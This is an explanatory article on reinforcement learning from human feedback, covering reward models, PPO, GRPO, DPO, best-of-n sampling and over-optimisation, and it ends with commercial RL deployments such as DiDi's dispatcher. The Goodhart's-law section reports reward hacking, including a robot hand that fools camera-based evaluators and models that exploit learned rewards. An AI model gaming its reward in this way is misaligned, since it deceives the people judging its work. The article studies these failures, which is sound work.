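# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its commercial use and the problem of reward over-optimisation

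## Reinforcement learning, language models and why people are asked to judge answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on human judgement. People compare two answers from a system and record which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and further training adjusts the system to produce answers that the second model scores highly. AI companies use the method mostly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

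### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal of success. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat repeatedly reads the temperature and takes an action, switching the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule that determines the action from the reading. After each action it receives a reward, a number that is higher when it is doing its job well. Nobody programs the policy, which starts out more or less random, so the temperature swings wildly at first. Over many rounds, the actions that brought more reward become more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

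An engineer could instead train the thermostat by imitation, recording what a sensible person does with the heater switch and training the thermostat to reproduce those choices. This is a case of supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct response and the learner has to match it. Imitation is simpler where it is possible, but it needs someone who can show the right behaviour, and nothing in the training pushes the learner to do better than its examples. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell good results from bad ones, but the learner has to explore, which means trying actions, often a very large number of them, before anyone knows how good they are.

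Reinforcement learning depends on the source of the reward. A thermometer can supply it for a thermostat, and the rules of chess or Go determine who has won. No comparable instrument or rule exists for judging a paragraph of advice or a summary of a news story.

### What a language model learns from text

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers give it a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust it to assign a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. With enough of this training, a model can continue almost any passage plausibly.

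A language model trained to predict text may continue a request instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example from GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced similar requests, such as to explain gravity, relativity or the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, since an instruction on a web page may well be one item in a list, but it is useless as an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

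The obvious fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on good answers that people have written to sample prompts. The model learns to answer, which is a large improvement, but it is still learning to imitate, because the training maximises the likelihood of human-written text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that such training treats inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym as the same kind of error, and that the model has to give probability to poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

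Another problem is that the model continues text written by people during supervised training, but continues its own text in use. An early mistake can then lead it into situations that no demonstration covered. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that supervised training alone could not correct such mistakes, and they expected long dialogues to be especially prone to them.

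Both stages train the model to imitate existing text rather than directly optimising for answers that people find good, so the quality of its answers depends on the quality of that text.

### Why there is no formula for a good answer

Reinforcement learning could optimise for quality directly if someone could write a formula for the reward. Well before RLHF, researchers tried this for language with automatic scores such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which measure how far a text overlaps with a human-written reference. But a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get the main fact wrong. Ziegler and colleagues quote earlier researchers who concluded that training on ROUGE alone can make a model's writing worse. Nobody knows how to write a better formula, which would have to cover at least accuracy, relevance, tone and length, and weigh them differently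 for a tax question and a bedtime story.

The same difficulty arises outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. A simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Demonstrating the task may not help either, for instance when the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's.

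People can often recognise a behaviour when they see it. Someone who can neither perform a backflip nor write an equation for one can still say which of two attempts looks more like it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) illustrates this with a simulated robot. Researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, a formula that combined backward rotation with height and a few other quantities. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one that had learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers judged the elegance themselves and had also supplied the 900 choices, so this is an illustration more than a measurement.

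### Why people compare instead of scoring

Ziegler and colleagues began by asking labellers (the people whom a developer pays to judge outputs) to rate answers from 1 to 10. They gave this up, although a score carries more information, at least in principle, than a choice between two answers, because it also records how much better one is. Two competent labellers would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert one person's numbers into another's. Many scores bunched around 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted as the model changed during training, because labellers adjusted to the new samples, and a 7 late in training no longer meant what it had at the start.

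Comparisons need no scale, so they avoid most of this trouble. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran a test with simulated judges, which removed human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better than scores as training data on robot-control tasks, but neither was reliably better on Atari video games. The case for comparisons therefore rests mainly on people's ability to make them consistently, although they also have a mathematical advantage on some tasks.

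Asking people to compare answers does not guarantee agreement either. When members of Ziegler's team each picked the best of four texts, two of them agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Agreement involving the hired labellers was lower, between 38 and 46 per cent. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it comes from the task. If one summary is accurate but clumsy and another reads well but leaves out the main point, honest judges will differ over which fault is worse.

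### From simulated robots to chatbots

Even quick comparisons are too slow to serve as the reward directly, because a reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience and no one can judge all of it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled up the use of a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score behaviour that no human has looked at. In their set-up, a person occasionally sees two clips of a robot's or game-player's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give the preferred clip a higher score. Meanwhile, training adjusts the policy to raise the predicted score, and the policy's new behaviour supplies clips for the next comparisons.

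People in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did. With 700 comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons for each. In Qbert, the system failed to get past the first level when it learned from real human feedback. Still, human feedback had become affordable enough for serious use. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing in the same training run.

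Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the terms used for the thermostat, the situation is now a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the language model, which gives each possible answer a probability. Lambert points out that this is far from textbook reinforcement learning. There is usually a single step, since one answer does not determine the next prompt. The policy starts out as a capable model, whereas a textbook policy starts with random behaviour. The reward also comes from a model that the designers trained and can change.

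A small amount of feedback was enough to change a model's style. After 5,000 human judgements on cheerful continuations of a story, labellers preferred the new model's text to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases. For vivid description the figure was 86 per cent. Summarising was harder. With 60,000 judgements, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which skipped irrelevant openings and copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. On the Reddit posts, labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. But the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words. They suspected that labellers in a hurry were checking mainly for copying, because a copied sentence is easy to verify.

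OpenAI returned to summaries in 2020 and supervised the labellers more closely. It then applied the method to customers' requests in general with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues describe. ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022.

### When a measure becomes a target

The copied summaries are a mild case of a problem that economists had described decades earlier. *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's book, quotes the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1984 that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law, which the lecture credits to Hoskin (1996), is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

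In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged its attempts through a camera. The trained policy put the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video although the hand held nothing. Here the true reward, meaning the quality that people actually want, is a firm grip on the object. The proxy reward is the learned score that training raises, and it reflected how the scene looked on video. The proxy is useful because it agrees with the true reward for most attempts, but in this case the hand could score well without gripping the object. This is an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward by exploiting errors in the proxy.

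Over-optimisation is the corresponding pattern over the course of training. Suppose the hand had first learned to grip the object fairly often, and further training had then replaced the real grips with the camera trick. The proxy reward would have kept rising while the true reward fell. *Lecture 9* likewise says that the true objective typically improves early in training and gets worse later. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, because a policy can over-optimise even on prompts that were not in its training data.

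The evaluators in this example were fooled, but a reward model can be wrong even when every human judgement behind it is sound. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes this problem in the game Pong. When human feedback stopped early in training, the policy went on to reach situations that no person had judged, and the reward model sometimes overestimated their value. One policy hit the ball back and forth indefinitely because the learned reward was higher for an endless rally than for winning or losing a point. OpenAI dealt with the robot hand by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth, whereas the Pong failure required new human comparisons as the policy changed.

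Some tasks do not need a learned reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a check, such as a unit test for a computer program or the known answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert describes RLVR as central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Two open questions

In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for their foundational work on reinforcement learning. In its announcement, ACM (2025) called AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017 the most prominent example of the technique. It named ChatGPT as another major achievement and explained that the second phase of ChatGPT's training uses RLHF. AlphaGo was a research demonstration,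 whereas ChatGPT is a product with paying customers, so RLHF may be what made reinforcement learning commercially successful.

An award citation is not enough to show that RLHF is the main commercial use of reinforcement learning. The same announcement also lists internet advertising, chip design, network congestion control and supply chains among the uses of reinforcement learning, and it does not rank any of them by revenue or number of users. Language models are also now trained with RLVR as well as RLHF, so part of the revenue from those models can be credited to RLVR. Settling the question would require financial and usage records.

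The other question is how far developers can optimise a learned reward before the answers stop improving. A reward model that is right about most ordinary answers may be badly wrong about the unusual ones that intensive training tends to produce. If answers keep improving over a wide range of optimisation, careful engineers can manage over-optimisation as a nuisance, but a narrow range would limit what training on human approval can achieve, however much computing a company uses.

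## How a reward model and policy optimisation fine-tune a language model

How strongly training optimises a learned reward depends on choices that developers make at every stage, from the instructions they give labellers to the number of updates they run. Ouyang and colleagues published most of these choices for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish. Later recipes have more stages and more data, but Lambert still regards InstructGPT's recipe as the foundation of modern RLHF.

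### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the training-data supplier Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they ranked answers, flagged sensitive text and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI chose people who wrote good replies and whose rankings and flags mostly matched those of its researchers.

The project also needed prompts that were plain instructions. Customers did not often send these to the original GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first ones. OpenAI trained an early model on the labellers' answers, and customers who tried that model supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. Nearly half of these prompts were requests for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and about 12 per cent were open questions. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

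For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with answers labellers wrote. It trained GPT-3 models of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). One copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, which further training changes. Developers keep another copy frozen as the reference model and measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

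Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. This was an efficient use of their time because each ranking yields a preference comparison for every pair of answers, which means six comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine.

The labellers, who had been screened and trained, agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. This is well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, but they still disagreed about more than a quarter of the pairs. The instructions also changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because this was what it really cared about. The comparisons therefore differed somewhat from the true reward even before OpenAI trained a reward model on them.

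### From rankings to a score

A reward model has to turn these comparisons into one score per answer. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

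The logistic function σ converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent.

Training compares these probabilities with the labellers' choices. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

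loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where log is the natural logarithm. If the labeller did choose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is 1.31. Reducing the average loss raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers the scores of rejected ones, and the adjustment is largest for comparisons that the reward model gets badly wrong.

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. OpenAI therefore fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also gives the same score difference in two quite different situations. A 73 per cent preference for A could mean that every labeller finds the choice fairly close, or that 73 per cent of labellers firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. A policy that maximises the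 score will favour A in both cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun count such differences between labellers among the basic statistical problems of the method.

To build the reward model, OpenAI took a language model and replaced the layer that produces token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. It used one reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of all sizes. A version with 175 billion parameters could predict the comparisons slightly better, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computation. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as separate examples, the model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because the pairs from one ranking largely repeat one another. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step.

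OpenAI tested whether reward models had learned more than the tastes of particular labellers. It split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested how well they predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 per cent of the time for the left-out group, against 72.4 per cent for labellers whose choices were in the training data. This is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so there was little room to do better on such comparisons. However, the test covered answers much like those in the training data, not the new kinds of answer that a policy reaches during optimisation.

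### Raising the score in small steps

The next stage adjusts the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model. It maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy, reference model)

The average is over prompts and the policy's answers to them. KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. One estimates it by drawing many answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result, in nats, is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient λ, which many papers write as β, determines how heavily drift is penalised. InstructGPT used λ = 0.02, so a drift of 10 nats subtracted 0.2 points from the reward.

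Ouyang and colleagues included this penalty to reduce over-optimisation, since the reward model is most reliable on text similar to what labellers judged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy may collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

Developers use reinforcement learning to maximise this objective, sampling answers and making the better ones more likely. Ordinary calculus alone is not enough because an answer is a string of separate tokens, which cannot be varied smoothly to raise the score. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers had tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

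Each round of PPO starts with the policy answering a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each complete answer, and the training software subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token.

The reward model scores the whole answer, but the policy chose the answer one token at a time, so PPO has to estimate which tokens helped. It uses another network, the value model, to predict the final score from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. If the prediction is 0.4 before a token and 0.6 after it, the change at that token is 0.2. PPO adds this change to a weighted sum of the changes at later tokens. The total is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's usual choice at that point. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

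These estimates are reliable only for a policy close to the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore limits how much an update can gain from any one token. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability at the start of the round, and let A now stand for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage began with a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rising once that probability reaches 0.12, so a larger change gains nothing. For a token with a negative advantage the corresponding limit is 0.08. Taking the minimum of the two terms matters when an update has moved a token in the wrong direction. The unclipped term is then the smaller one, and training can still correct the mistake in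 full.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, measured the effect of limiting policy updates. They trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the results so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, it was −0.39, worse than random, because training failed badly on one task. The networks were much smaller than language models, so the results support limiting updates in general, but not any particular value of ε.

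The KL penalty is still needed when clipping is used. Clipping compares the policy with its version at the start of each round, so small changes over many rounds can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty compares the policy with the same frozen reference model throughout training.

In this stage, InstructGPT's policies generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. Training took 500 rounds of 512 answers, with eight updates per round.

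The training also made early versions worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI largely fixed this by mixing in further updates on the original pretraining text, and the models it named InstructGPT were trained this way.

### What people thought of the results

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given an introduction written to help it follow instructions.

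These figures overstate RLHF's contribution, because InstructGPT had also been trained on the demonstrations and GPT-3 had not. In a fairer comparison, labellers preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations, so the reward model and PPO improved considerably on imitation alone.

Many of the labellers who evaluated the models had also supplied the training data, and none of them had written the customers' prompts. OpenAI therefore hired other labellers who had produced no training data, and these new labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned only the preferences of the original 40 labellers, although the new ones came from the same suppliers and OpenAI did not test broader groups of users.

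InstructGPT's answers were more accurate than GPT-3's in some ways, as well as more appealing. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up facts in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

### Cheaper estimates of the advantage

PPO is computationally demanding partly because its value model is a large language model that needs training. Developers must run this model alongside the policy, the reward model and the reference model, making four in total. In the chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert describes how developers later turned to algorithms that need less memory because they have no value model. These algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

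REINFORCE-style methods can treat the whole answer as one action. The answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is a typical reward used for comparison. In REINFORCE leave-one-out, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1 and each of the others has an advantage of −1/3.

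Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) combines a baseline of this kind with PPO's clipping. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent. On the harder MATH problems the score rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out GRPO's estimate:

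advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For the same four answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

When the reward comes from a reward model, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify differences that are mostly noise. Two answers scored 2.00 and 2.02 receive advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two answers scored 0 and 1, even though a labeller would be almost equally likely to prefer either answer in the first pair. GRPO's advantage estimates are also coarser than PPO's. When the reward covers only the complete answer, every token receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step in a solution that ends up correct.

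### The best possible policy for a given reward

All these algorithms search for a policy that makes the KL-penalised objective as large as possible. In principle there is no need to search, because the best policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving answer y, and π₀(y) the reference model's. The objective is the sum over all answers of

π(y) × [r(y) − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

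The reward r(y) is the same as λ log exp(r(y)/λ), so it can move inside the logarithm. Each term then becomes

−λ π(y) log(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)))

The product π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) is nearly a set of probabilities, except that it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total over all answers, Z, gives a proper distribution:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

With this substitution, the objective equals λ log Z − λ KL(π, q). The policy does not affect λ log Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π = q. The best policy's probability for each answer is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

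Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1. A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 1. At λ = 0.5, B's weight becomes 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74, while A's stays at 0.9. After rescaling, B has a probability of about 45 per cent. Always giving answer B would produce more reward, but it would also increase drift to 2.3 nats, and the objective would be −0.15 instead of 0.25. At λ = 0.1, the penalty on drift is small enough for B's probability to rise to over 99.9 per cent.

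The formula only reweights answers that the reference model could already give, but it can change their probabilities drastically. At λ = 0.1, an extra 1.4 points of reward is enough to make an answer as likely as one that the reference model favours by a million to one. If the reward model mistakenly gives that much extra reward to a kind of answer that the reference model almost never produces, the best policy will produce it often.

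InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 makes the effect far stronger. A one-point lead in score represents a 73 per cent preference among labellers, but at the optimum it multiplies an answer's odds by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, so the policy almost always chooses that answer. Training ran for only about 4,000 updates and presumably stopped well short of this optimum, so InstructGPT's behaviour depended on how long OpenAI trained it as well as on λ.

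Computing the best policy directly is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible answer to a prompt, and there are too many to enumerate even when answers are short. The formula is still useful because it gives a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Training on comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. If the best policy is known, one can recover the reward that it optimises:

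r(y) = λ log(q(y) / π₀(y)) + λ log Z

This expression still contains the intractable Z, but Z cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same Z. In the example with λ = 0.5, B's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.45, a ratio of 4.5, and A's fell from 0.90 to 0.55, a ratio of about 0.61. The difference between the logarithms of these ratios, multiplied by λ, is 1, which is the original difference in reward.

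The probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another can therefore be written in terms of the policy, with no reward model. Putting it into the loss from the reward model's training gives direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(λ log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − λ log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss gives more weight to comparisons that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

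DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of comparisons, so developers do not have to train a reward model or a value model, or generate new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or exceeded the quality of existing methods on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

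DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. Its comparisons usually involve answers from the reference model, and in its basic form it collects no judgements on the new answers that the policy begins to give. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, the loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger proportion. Researchers have also found over-optimisation with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still does better than the simpler methods, although he concedes that its advantage is hard to quantify.

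### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n needs no further training of the language model. The reference model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Every reply therefore takes n times as much text generation. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers, so that it generates only one answer per prompt.

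Choosing the best of n answers changes the probabilities of the answers, as training does, so one can calculate the KL divergence from the reference model. Let an answer's rank, u, be the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. The rank of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has rank u when one of them has that rank and the other n − 1 rank lower, so the probability density is n × u^(n−1).

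This density is also the ratio between an answer's probability under best-of-n and its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the winning answer the average of log u is −1/n, and therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling with four answers per prompt gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original model, 16 answers give 1.8 and 1,000 give 5.9. The divergence grows so slowly with n that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers per prompt. Best-of-n is therefore a mild form of optimisation at any practical n, while PPO can continue until the policy has moved much further from the original model.

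The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. This is reasonable for long answers with finely graded scores, but not for the example with only A and B. In that example, best-of-4 returns B about 34 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 0.22 nats instead of 0.64.

### Whether RLHF is really reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT's training environment a "bandit" environment, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because each episode ends after a single scored answer. In Go, by contrast, each move changes the board, the opponent replies, and a mistake may matter only 50 moves later. RLHF usually omits the discounting of distant rewards that textbook algorithms usually apply to such delays, because all the tokens in an answer share one score. One can also treat each token as a separate action, as PPO's value model does, but each action then only makes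 the text one token longer. Multi-turn conversations are closer to the textbook case because the user's next message may depend on the model's reply.

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, argued in a post called *RLHF is just barely RL* that the method barely counts as reinforcement learning. He imagined DeepMind training AlphaGo the same way. People would pick the board position they preferred from each pair. A reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

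Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. What looks good to people is a poor substitute for winning the game. Worse, training would soon lead to strange positions that the reward model scored very highly although they were not good. He thought language models had the same problems, and described assistants that respond to many prompts by repeating the word "the" because the reward model, for some reason, rates this as excellent. He wrote that developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving against the real rules of Go. InstructGPT was trained for roughly 4,000 updates, which is consistent with this limit.

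Formally, a bandit problem is a simple case of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the Markov decision process, the general framework of reinforcement learning, includes the bandit version of RLHF. *REBEL* (2024) also treats an entire answer as one action, but says its algorithm works for longer sequences of actions if the outcome of each action is predictable. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that researchers trained machine translation systems on user feedback in this way before large language models existed. A bandit learner still has to explore, as in any other reinforcement learning.

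This reply settles how to classify RLHF, but it does not answer Karpathy's main complaint, which is about the reward, not the number of steps. A game of Go with a learned reward would have many steps and a changing board, and would still fail in the way he describes. RLVR on mathematics problems can also involve just one prompt and one scored answer, yet its reward is much harder to exploit. Karpathy treated RLVR as a different case. In a review of 2025 that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, he described it as the new major stage of training and credited it with strategies that look like reasoning. He had said the year before, prior to that change, that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale.

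Karpathy also accepted that RLHF is useful, because people can pick out a good answer more easily than they can write one. His objection is therefore best understood as a testable prediction that optimising against a learned reward will help only up to a point.

The ordinary definition of reinforcement learning is the sensible one for counting commercial uses, and it includes training a policy with PPO or GRPO against a reward model. DPO is harder to include because, although it starts from the same objective, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons without trying new answers. Rafailov and colleagues present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. A company that says it trains on human preferences may therefore not be using reinforcement learning.

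## Records of reinforcement learning in commercial use outside language models

RLHF can be the main commercial use of reinforcement learning only if the other uses are few or small. Researchers have proposed many other uses, including in trading, medicine and factories, but companies have shown that they run far fewer of these in a live business. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) collected the public evidence on field uses, excluding games, robotics and most work on language models. Rawat found that such uses are rare and that few are adequately documented.

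### What counts as a confirmed deployment

Rawat looks for public evidence of what the learned policy controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how the company measured its effect. Many papers described as "real-world" lack this evidence because they report only simulations or replays of old data. One team, for example, used a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq records to train policies for selling large blocks of shares, but tested them on historical data instead of in live trading.

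The table follows Rawat's list of confirmed cases, with the effects that the survey reports.

| Use | Company | What the learned part decides | Scale | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | YouTube | Which videos go forward to a separate ranking model | Around a million videos | 0.85% more watch time from one change |
| Notifications | Facebook | Whether to send each notification | Some of Facebook's notifications | More user activity |
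| Advertising bids | Meta | Settings of an existing bidding formula | About 50 billion ad impressions per test | Gains of 0.16% and 0.17% |
| Advertising bids | Alibaba | One bidding setting per hour | 1,000 advertisers | 13% more purchases per unit of cost |
| Dispatch | DiDi | The value of having a driver in each location | Two-week test in five cities | 1.3% more driver income |
| Inventory | Alibaba | The size of each restocking order | Over a million pairs of product and warehouse | Stock held for one to two days less |
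| Video compression | YouTube | How strongly to compress each frame | Part of live traffic | 4% less data |
| Chip layout | Google | Where each component goes | Several generations of AI chips | No comparable figure |
| Cooling | Google and Trane | Settings for cooling equipment | Two sites | 9% and 13% less energy |

Rawat also lists InstructGPT as a case where reinforcement learning takes place during training and not in daily operation. Of the other entries, the cooling entry consists of two three-month trials, and the chip-layout policy produces a design that is then checked and manufactured as usual. The rest made live decisions in all or part of a large service.

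### Matching drivers with passengers

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispatcher that the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi built. It assigns drivers based on where each trip will leave them, as well as how close they are to the passenger. Always sending the nearest free driver keeps waits short, but it can leave a busy district without drivers a few minutes later.

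The system divides a city into small areas and keeps a table with one value, V, for each. This value estimates how much a driver who is now in that area will earn over the rest of the day. All the values start at zero, and the system corrects them as it assigns trips. For a trip from one area to another, the correction is

V(start) ← V(start) + α × [p × (fare + γV(end)) + (1 − p) × γV(start) − V(start)]

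p is the estimated probability that the trip goes ahead, α controls the size of the correction, and γ makes later income count for less. Suppose the starting area has a value of 35, the destination has a value of 30, the fare is 10, p is 0.8 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. The term in brackets is then 4, so an α of 0.1 raises the starting area's value to 35.4.

Every two seconds, the dispatcher scores the possible pairs of driver and passenger. The score combines the fare, the change in location value and a penalty for drawbacks such as a long pick-up, all multiplied by the probability that the trip goes ahead. Reinforcement learning supplies only the location values. For a driver in an area worth 35, a trip that pays 10 and ends in an area worth 30 gains 5, while a trip that pays 8 and ends in an area worth 40 gains 13. DiDi's real scores differ from this arithmetic because the system first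 converts fares and location values to a common scale. A standard matching algorithm then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score.

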